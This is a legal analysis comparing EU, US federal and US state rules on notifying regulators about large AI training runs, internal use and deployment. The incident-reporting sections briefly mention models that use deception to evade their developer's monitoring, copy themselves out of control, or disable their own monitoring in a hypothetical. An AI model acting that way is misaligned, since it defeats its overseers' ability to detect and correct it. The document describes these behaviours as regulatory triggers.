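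The last exclusion matters most because of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a parent model. The new model can gain much of the parent's ability while its own compute count stays below 10^25. That count would include the compute used to generate private training examples with the parent, but not the much larger amount used to train the parent.

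The exclusion is defensible if the developer has separately notified the Commission about the parent model, because the Commission then already knows about the larger run. It is harder to defend if the developer never releases the parent and considers it outside the Act. The Commission could still designate the distilled model, but it would first have to find out how capable that model was.

### What the notice contains and what happens next

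The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets or will meet the requirement. For the compute threshold, the European Commission asks providers to give their estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and explain how they reached it, including any approximations. The company in the first example could report 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and explain that it multiplied the number of parameters by the number of tokens by six. Providers file the notice through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

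That list does not include the run's start date, the data centre's location, test results or plans for managing risk. The Commission learns little more from an early notice than that a large model is coming and roughly how large it will be, but officials then know whom to question. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, encourages informal cooperation during training and can also formally demand information.

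A provider can start training without waiting for the Commission to respond to its notification, because Article 52 sets no waiting period and gives the Commission no power to refuse a training run. If the provider disputes the classification, the Commission decides only whether the extra duties for systemic-risk models apply.

Those duties, which include evaluating the model and securing it against theft, start later than the duty to notify, when the model actually meets the condition for classification. In the first example, the company would notify the Commission around the start of the run, and the model would enter the systemic-risk class on the fifteenth day.

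All of this assumes that the developer is a provider. The European Commission describes the duty to notify as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", which does not settle whether a developer with no plan to release its model has to notify. A later section discusses this question.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notice that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. In practice, the main argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

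Before training, that evidence can only be a forecast. The European Commission accepts predicted benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, which estimate a larger model's performance from that of smaller ones. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the model's architecture, its data and the tools it will use.

The EU procedure has the same weakness as the early drafts of SB 1047, which asked developers to judge a model's abilities before it existed. The consequences are milder in the EU because a provider that cannot prove its case must meet extra duties but can still train the model.

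The Commission also considers whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification and how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The model at 1.1 × 10^25 would therefore have a better chance of avoiding the classification than the one at 3.6 × 10^25. As developers build larger models, more models just above 10^25 should have a plausible case for avoiding it, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

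A provider could instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for this argument because, in its view, a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider can use the same safeguards to meet its duty to reduce those risks.

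The rule sensibly refuses to exempt a company for promising to install safeguards. Safeguards can fail, the company can weaken them after release, and an exemption would free it from the legal duty to keep them working. The rule does leave few arguments for a company that admits its model is among the most capable.

A provider that contests the classification must still comply while it waits for the Commission's decision, and Article 52 sets no deadline for one. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification, not from the date of the decision. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The Commission must show the provider a draft before rejecting its arguments and give it access to the file.

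A provider that has received an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can separately designate the model under the criteria it uses for smaller models.

A provider whose model the Commission designated under those criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model entered the class by passing the compute threshold. The arguments that provider sends with its notice therefore matter more, though it may have to write them before it has a model to test.

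### Failing to notify

If the Commission discovers a model that a provider should have reported, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk. The duties for such models apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider may already have been in breach for months. The provider can also be fined for failing to notify, up to 3% of turnover if its turnover exceeds €500 million.

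A provider that on 2 August 2025 was training or planning a model for the EU market that would cross the compute threshold had until the middle of that month to notify the Commission. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and it can now fine a provider that had still not notified it by then.

A failure to notify may remain punishable long afterward. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes procedural rules, still in draft in October 2026, that would set a five-year limitation period for fines. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, with a maximum of ten years.

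Unreported training runs are hard to detect. Article 52 of the AI Act puts the duty to notify only on the provider, whereas SB 1047 would also have made operators of large computing clusters keep records of customers preparing big runs. The AI Office therefore has to rely on other sources. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers who work with providers. An unreported run inside a company's own data centre would probably come to light only through an employee or the release of the model.

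### The US duty to report planned training

The United States introduced a reporting duty before the EU did. In October 2023, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce, in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

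The order's working threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies had to report:

- ongoing and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response

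Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Other parts of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers who used American cloud services to train large models, according to President Biden's message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used this power to collect at least one round of reports, through a mandatory survey it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

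In September 2024 the Bureau proposed to make reporting regular. Its draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and anyone in the country. They would have had to email the Bureau every quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The same duty would have applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second.

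The Bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded these thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would have been well below it. A dense model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would have needed more than 1.1 trillion parameters to exceed it.

The quarterly timetable could have produced earlier or later notice than the EU rule, depending on the calendar. A company that decided on 20 April to start a run in September would have reported it on 15 July, before training began. If it had instead planned to start on 1 May, the report would still have been due on 15 July, nearly eleven weeks into the run. Under the EU rule, the company would have had to notify the Commission by 4 May in both cases.

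But the American system would have collected much more information. After each notification, the Bureau would have sent questions about security, model weights and red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped large-scale training would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. As in the EU, companies would not have needed permission to train, and the rule gave the Bureau no power to stop a training run.

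The proposal also had a simpler trigger than the AI Act. It applied to anyone conducting "any AI model training run" above the threshold, whether or not the model would reach a market. A company training a model only for its own research would still have had to report the run and then answer questions about its tests.

The word "run" was the draft's weak point because companies were not required to add successive runs together, even though the definition of training covered both pre-training and fine-tuning. A developer that spent 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning could have argued that neither run passed 10^26. The EU's cumulative rule would count the two as one total.

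President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Public comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), had closed three months earlier, but the bureau never issued a final rule. Proposed rules are not binding, so the quarterly reports never began.

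### Federal reporting duties in December 2026

No general federal duty to report a training run appears to be in force in December 2026. The main federal measure on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, set up voluntary reviews before release. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier outline asked for 90 days, and that the final order forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance requirements.

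The order would not replace the old reporting duty even if every developer took part. The government selects models by testing their cyber capabilities and reviews them before a planned release, so it would not review a model that a company trains but does not plan to release. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the government defines the covered models too narrowly.

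Members of Congress have proposed mandatory rules, but these too focus on later stages. In July 2026, the Research Service pointed to a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing. It left open whether Congress should create federal testing requirements. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

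The federal government can still intervene over a particular model. The Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one with advanced cyber capabilities, though that model already existed. An American company planning a training run of 10^26 operations for a model it will sell in Europe has to notify the European Commission but has no equivalent duty to notify the US federal government.

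## Duties on placing a model on the EU market

A provider may have to notify the European Commission about a model before training it, but most of its other duties under the AI Act depend on placing the model on the market. The EU borrowed this trigger from its rules for products such as toys and machinery. The trigger suits the Act's stated purpose of improving the internal market (Council of the EU, 2024, recital 1) but is less suited to some of the risks, because a thief can steal a model, or a company can lose control of it, before the provider places it on the market.

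### What counts as placing on the market

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of a model on the Union market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. The supplier does not have to charge for it, so a free chatbot counts. A university that trains a model purely for research has a good argument that it is not acting commercially. The European Commission dropped several such models from the worked examples in its guidelines because it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

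The guidelines list several ways to place a model on the market for the first time:

- offering it through a cloud service or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use it
- uploading it to a public repository for download, or including it in a software library
- supplying a physical copy, or copying it onto a customer's own computers
- building it into a chatbot on a website or into a mobile app

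The Commission also counts some internal processes, which a later section discusses.

A company that builds its own model into its own AI system places the model on the market when it makes the system available, so the duties apply even if it sells only the finished product. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) applies the same rule. The 2026 amendments made the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). A company that runs a chatbot on its own model therefore answers to the AI Office for both.

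Under the examples, copying a model onto one customer's computers is enough to trigger the duties, so a private trial with ten paying European companies would trigger them too. The examples do not cover outside testers, whereas California's SB 53 has an express exception for them. A provider in the EU would have to argue that testing is part of development and that the testers receive the model only to evaluate it. That argument is convincing for a government institute, but less so for a customer who tries the model on real work and keeps the results.

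### Release outside the EU

Because the definition refers to the Union market, a company can release a model elsewhere without triggering these duties. If it launches a chatbot in the United States and blocks European users, millions of people may use the model for months before any duty arises in Europe. Article 2 covers anyone who places a model on the Union market, wherever they are established, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps this rule.

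This is a weakness in a law concerned with cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a criminal could use the American chatbot to attack a hospital in Europe and do as much damage as with a European product.

A model can also reach the EU market through another company's product. Suppose an American developer supplies its model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. According to the European Commission, the sale in France places the model on the EU market, and the American developer is its provider. The developer can avoid this only if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU, including as part of other companies' products. In that case, the Canadian company becomes the provider.

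That outcome closes a loophole, but the Canadian company may be unable to perform the duties. It would have to document the training process and summarise the training data without having seen the training or collected the data. Unless the developer helped, its safest course would be to keep the product off the EU market.

### What the provider owes

Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models of any size, and Article 55 adds duties for those with systemic risk.

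| Duty | Models covered | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | All, except some open-source models | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies building on the model (Article 53) | All, except some open-source models | Those companies |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | All | Commission, on request |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | All | The public |
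| Authorised representative in the EU (Article 54) | Models from providers outside the EU, except some open-source models | The representative acts for the provider |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation and cybersecurity (Article 55) | Systemic-risk models | Commission, on request |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 55) | Systemic-risk models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

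The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the technical documentation to cover how the provider trained and tested the model, the evaluation results, and details such as the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The copyright policy must respect "reservations of rights", by which copyright owners refuse to let others mine their work for data. Providers must use the AI Office's template for the public summary of training content.

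A provider based outside the EU must appoint its representative before it places the model on the market. The duties in Article 53 have no separate deadlines, so the provider needs the documents, the policy and the summary ready at launch. It does not need the Commission's approval to launch.

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development as well as its release and use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

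### How the duties reach back into training

Duties that arise only on release still affect how a careful company trains its model. The company has to keep records during training so that it can document the process afterwards. If it ignored copyright owners' opt-outs when it collected its data, writing a copyright policy at launch will not remove their work from the model.

The European Commission applies some duties during training. It treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, excluding smaller experimental runs beforehand. From then on, the provider must continuously assess and reduce systemic risks, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. It must also apply its copyright policy throughout the lifecycle. This starting point is odd for copyright because a developer collects much of its data before the large run begins.

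The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to continue after release. Suppose a company releases a model and then uses reinforcement learning to make it much better at finding security flaws. The improved version is still the same model, so the company must assess its risks even while it keeps that version internal. Under SB 53, by contrast, a substantially modified version needs a new transparency report only when the developer deploys it.

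The lifecycle approach has good support in the Act. Article 55 refers to risks from development, and recitals 114 and 115 call for risk management and security along the entire lifecycle. The notification rule also applies once a company knows that its model will cross the compute threshold. This rule would make little sense if a company became a provider only on release, since the Commission could then hardly expect notice during training.

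But other parts of the Act point to a later start. Under recital 97 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers' obligations should apply once they have placed their models on the market. The recital also excludes models used for research and development before that point from the definition of a general-purpose model. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies the same exclusion in Article 3(63) and in Article 2(8), which limits the scope of the whole Act. These articles carry more weight than the recital, because recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create or remove duties.

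### Whether a provider can breach the duties during training

The example company from the previous section trains a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 chips, intending to sell it in Europe. Training starts on 1 March 2027 and crosses the threshold on 15 March. In early April, a thief copies the unfinished model from a badly protected server. Training finishes on 22 April, and the company launches the model in the EU on 1 September.

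On the Commission's reading, the company was already in breach of Article 55 when the model was stolen, because the duty to protect the model applied from 15 March, when it entered the systemic-risk class. If the theft had happened on 10 March, the company would not have been in breach even on this reading, because the model was still below the threshold.

The company would reply that Article 2(8) excluded its work in April because it was still developing the model and had not placed it on the market. If a court agreed, the Commission would have to decide whether the September launch made the earlier failure punishable. A fine for a security failure would be hard to justify, because the duty would not have applied in April and the company might have protected its servers well by September.

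A retrospective approach works better for documentation and copyright. A company that launches without adequate records of its training breaches Article 53 on launch day, although it made the mistake months earlier. It can avoid the breach by delaying the launch until it has reconstructed the records, but it may be unable to repair a model trained on data it should not have used. For models already on the market before August 2025, but not for newer ones, the European Commission accepts that providers need not retrain them or make them "unlearn" data where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such cases.

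The Commission's reading better serves the purpose of Article 55, because a security duty that began at release would not have covered this theft, but the company has the better argument on the wording of Article 2(8). Until the Court of Justice of the European Union settles the question, the Commission has a firm legal basis for punishing a breach during training only if the company breached the duty to notify. For the other duties, it will probably prefer to bring cases after release, when the company can no longer dispute that it is a provider.

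China ties its duties more closely to release than the EU does. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, cover services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service to the public there. A company could therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without having any duties under the measures, although other Chinese laws would still apply. Once the company offers a public service, Article 7 requires it to use lawful sources of training data and respect intellectual property, including in training it has already done. But the measures contain no compute threshold and no duty to tell the government about a training run.

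### When the Code of Practice requires a framework and a report

The AI Act does not specify how often to test a model or when to send the results to the Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides many such details. Companies can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55.

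A company that signs the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must adopt a framework, a document explaining how the company assesses and manages systemic risks across its models. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office access to the full text within five business days.

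A separate model report must explain in detail why the company considers that model's risks acceptable. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The company must also describe how it has used the model, including any use in developing other models. The AI Office should normally have the report by the time the model reaches the market.

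If the company in the example had signed the chapter and had no earlier framework, its latest dates would be as follows.

| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Company estimates its compute and starts training |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission; the run crosses 10^25 FLOP |
| 12 April | Framework must be final |
| 19 April | AI Office must have access to the framework |
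| 22 April | Large training run ends |
| 1 September | Launch in the EU; model report due |
| 22 September | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office permits a delay |

The AI Office would therefore see the framework only three days before the training run ended. A company that has already released a large model should have a framework and would only need to update it.

The possible delay in September is a concession to companies that want to launch quickly. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the reasons for accepting the risks but can leave out the full test results. Officials could therefore be relying on the company's conclusions for the first three weeks after launch, without seeing much of the evidence.

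The European Commission asks signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, during training. Each company chooses when to run them, for example after a certain amount of compute or at a new stage of development. A full assessment is due before release, and again if something seriously undermines the company's reasons for accepting the risks. Between April and September, the AI Office would have to ask for the test results or wait for the report, although the company would have to tell it about a serious incident.

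In the framework, companies must also set "risk tiers", which are levels of dangerous capability, and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The Office can thus learn, before training starts, that a company expects to have a much more dangerous model in, say, eighteen months.

Signatories also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must reduce them and assess them again before proceeding. Early drafts of SB 1047 similarly told companies not to train a model when the risk was unreasonable, but the EU commitment is more workable because a company can test saved copies of the model during training. Each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk but must justify it to the AI Office.

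The security commitment lasts until the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them, so storing an abandoned model does not end it. The commitment does not cover models less capable than one that anyone can already download. The company has five days to file an initial report after a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out of the company's control. It has two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten after a death, and fifteen after other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

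### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, and it had announced in advance that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have both published the weights of large models, are not on the list either.

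Companies that have not signed the Code must still meet all their duties under the Act if they place models on the EU market. They are not bound by the Code's deadlines, so they do not have to produce a framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission. The Commission expects them to explain how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their measures with those in the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

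The Commission cooperates more closely with signatories and may reduce their fines to reflect the commitments they have carried out. A signatory can withdraw at any time, which weakens its promise to stop developing a model with unacceptable risks. That promise matters most when a commercially important model has failed its tests, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to withdraw. Its duties under Article 55 would continue after withdrawal, but the Commission would have to show that the Act itself required the company to stop.

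### The Commission's powers since August 2026

To enforce these duties, the Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The scientific panel can also prompt a request. Stan notes that a provider can be fined for refusing a request for information.

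If a provider's documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. These evaluations matter because a provider chooses which tests to run and may miss an ability that a more determined tester would find.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. The provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them legally binding. Although Article 93 refers to requests and not orders, a provider that refuses one can be fined up to the same maximum as for breaching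 the Act's other duties.

These powers are much stronger after a model's release than before it, because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern its availability. The Commission could argue that pausing a dangerous training run is a measure to reduce risk, but Article 93 does not mention training. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A company with an unreleased model could still object that it was not yet a provider, and the Commission would have to rely on the same disputed reading of the Act as in the stolen-model example.

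### Recalling a model after people have downloaded it

The Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems but not for models. Article 3 defines recall as any measure aiming to get a system back, take it out of service or disable its use, and withdrawal as any measure aiming to prevent others in the supply chain from making it available. The Commission will presumably give the terms similar meanings for models.

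A company that keeps a model on its own servers can easily recall it by switching off access for every customer at once, and nobody outside the company retains a copy. Recall is harder if customers have installed the model on their own computers, but the company knows who they are and may have a contract that requires them to delete it.

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. If the model proves dangerous, the developer can still make it harder to find by removing the files from its own page and asking other websites to do the same. It can also warn European businesses to stop using the model. These steps would do little to stop a criminal group that had already saved a copy.

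A developer that has published a model's weights could probably still comply with a recall request, because the definition of a recall covers measures *aiming* to get a system back or disable it, which seems to require a serious attempt but not success. The Commission could fine the developer for failing to assess the risk properly before publication, but the fine would not remove the model from circulation. The European Commission's examples of safety measures in the Code include withholding the weights at first and limiting access to vetted users. For an open model, that period of limited access may be the last chance to discover a serious danger while the developer can still address it.

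The Act, with good reason, does not exempt open models from the duties on systemic risk. Its open-source exemptions cover the duties to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies building on the model, and appoint an authorised representative. They apply only if anyone can freely use, change and redistribute the model without paying, so a research-only licence does not qualify. Even then, the provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because publishing the weights reveals little about the data.

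The provider of an openly released model loses these exemptions if the model has systemic risk, and must also comply with Article 55. The European Commission explains the exemptions partly by the transparency that open release provides. Outsiders can examine a published model, which replaces some of the documentation, but they do so too late to replace an evaluation before release.

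## Deployment and internal use under California, New York and Illinois law

California, New York and Illinois impose duties when a company starts to train a very large model, when it uses the model internally, and when it deploys it, whereas most of the EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market. California's law, SB 53, came first, in 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and said it relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. New York and Illinois then copied most of California's definitions word for word.

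### Starting to train

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. It does not have to register or tell the state. From then on, regardless of its revenue, it must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also must not silence or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

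The $500 million test for a *large* frontier developer uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company's category can change on 1 January. If a company trained its model in 2025 and its revenue rose from $450 million that year to $700 million in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, regardless of what it is doing with the model at the time.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects. Several apply before a model is released, such as security for unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but the ten subjects do not include the decision to start training.

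The company chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own framework. The company can change that framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. It could apparently drop a safeguard on 1 June, start using a model internally on 2 June and not tell the public until 1 July.

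Later training counts towards the threshold. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26. If the company planned both stages, it is a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training. If it decided on the reinforcement learning only afterwards, it becomes one no later than the start of that stage.

Fine-tuning another company's model is different because California and New York both count the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Suppose a software firm downloads a model that someone else trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own. The result is a frontier model, but the firm has used only 1% of the threshold amount, so it is not a frontier developer in either state.

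The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed does not mention the computing power a developer intends to use. It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company three days into a run could argue that the act does not yet cover it because it has not used that much. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the words "initiates the training of" with almost no purpose. California's wording avoids the dispute by including intended use.

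### What counts as deploying a model

Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it gives an outsider access for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count. New York uses the same definition, and Illinois adds "researching" to the excluded purposes.

The exclusion clearly covers a security firm that red-teams an unreleased model. It less clearly covers a bank that tries the model for two weeks before deciding whether to buy it, because none of the three statutes specifies whose purpose matters. The bank is evaluating the model, but for its own business, and the developer may mainly want a sale.

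Because of the extra word in Illinois's law, giving a university laboratory access to a model to study how it reasons does not count as deployment, but giving it access for other research, such as studying proteins, does.

The statutes use the term "affiliate" to add up a corporate group's revenue, but they do not define "third party". A developer could therefore argue that its parent company's engineers are not third parties, and that it can let thousands of them use the model without deploying it. That reading would not cover a product the parent offers to the public, because the public would then be using the model.

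The transparency report that a developer must provide on deployment need only include the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format.

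Developers can include the report in the system card or model card they often publish with a new model. Because they may publish the report at launch, outsiders are not guaranteed a chance to object beforehand.

### Using a model inside the company

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and to follow that framework. The summaries it sends to California's Office of Emergency Services must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not directly require an assessment by any particular date, so the timing and depth of assessments depend largely on what the company has promised to do.

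In California, a developer can replace the default three-month schedule with another reasonable one by informing the Office in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state agency must agree to the change, which makes it harder for a developer to switch to annual summaries.

The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. California requires the Office to review incident reports but not these summaries, and the Office's annual public report will cover only incidents. New York's statute expressly allows officials to share the summaries with other parts of government. SB 53 gives that express permission for incident reports and employees' complaints, but not for the summaries.

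Even so, this is the only regular way any of the three states will learn about the risks of a model that a company uses but never releases. It applies only to large developers, so a company with little revenue could use an equally powerful model to automate its own research without having to send the state any summaries.

### Reporting incidents

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be:

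- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

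Deception is the only item on the list that does not require actual harm, so it is the most likely to arise while a company is using the model only internally. Theft alone does not count, so if a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report it in any of the three states. This gap is serious because a warning is most useful before the thief uses the model. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of harm.

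The deadlines also start at different points. Suppose engineers find strong signs on 3 May that a model has been disabling its own monitoring, and confirm it on 10 May. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the report is probably due on 6 May. California allows 15 days from discovery, so the report there is due on 25 May if discovery means confirmation.

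New York and Illinois also copied California's 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's final text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, has nearly the same filing rule as the Illinois act. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs.

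This filing requirement looks like the strictest early duty in the three states, since a company must file before it develops anything in the state. But the statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. The Attorney General might also treat the missing statement as a failure to transmit a required document, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation.

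Both states will publish lists of the companies that have filed. When a new name appears, competitors and journalists can infer that the company has trained a model above 10^26 operations or is about to start.

New York also requires more of the framework. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's duties could grow without new legislation, because the new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules. The office may also consider further reporting requirements, including having companies send it their frameworks directly.

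Illinois's main addition is an annual outside audit, required from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and assesses its internal controls. Morrison Foerster describes these as safety audits of frontier models, but the act does not require the auditor to test a model.

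A compliance audit is still useful because the auditor can read the unredacted documents and check whether the company ran the tests it promised, including tests on unreleased models. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

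| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Access that is not deployment | Developing or evaluating the model | Developing or evaluating the model | Researching, developing or evaluating the model |
| Filing before development in the state | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
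| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The maximum penalties in the table apply only to large developers. In 2027, a large developer that deploys a model in Illinois must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. Most of these developers will already have one because California requires it.

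### How New York gave up its ban on unsafe deployment

New York's legislature originally passed a bill much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by crimes a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

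The bill also defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use of the model, except for training, developing or evaluating it, testing other frontier models, or complying with the law. The ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk would therefore have applied to a company that used the model only internally, for example to write software.

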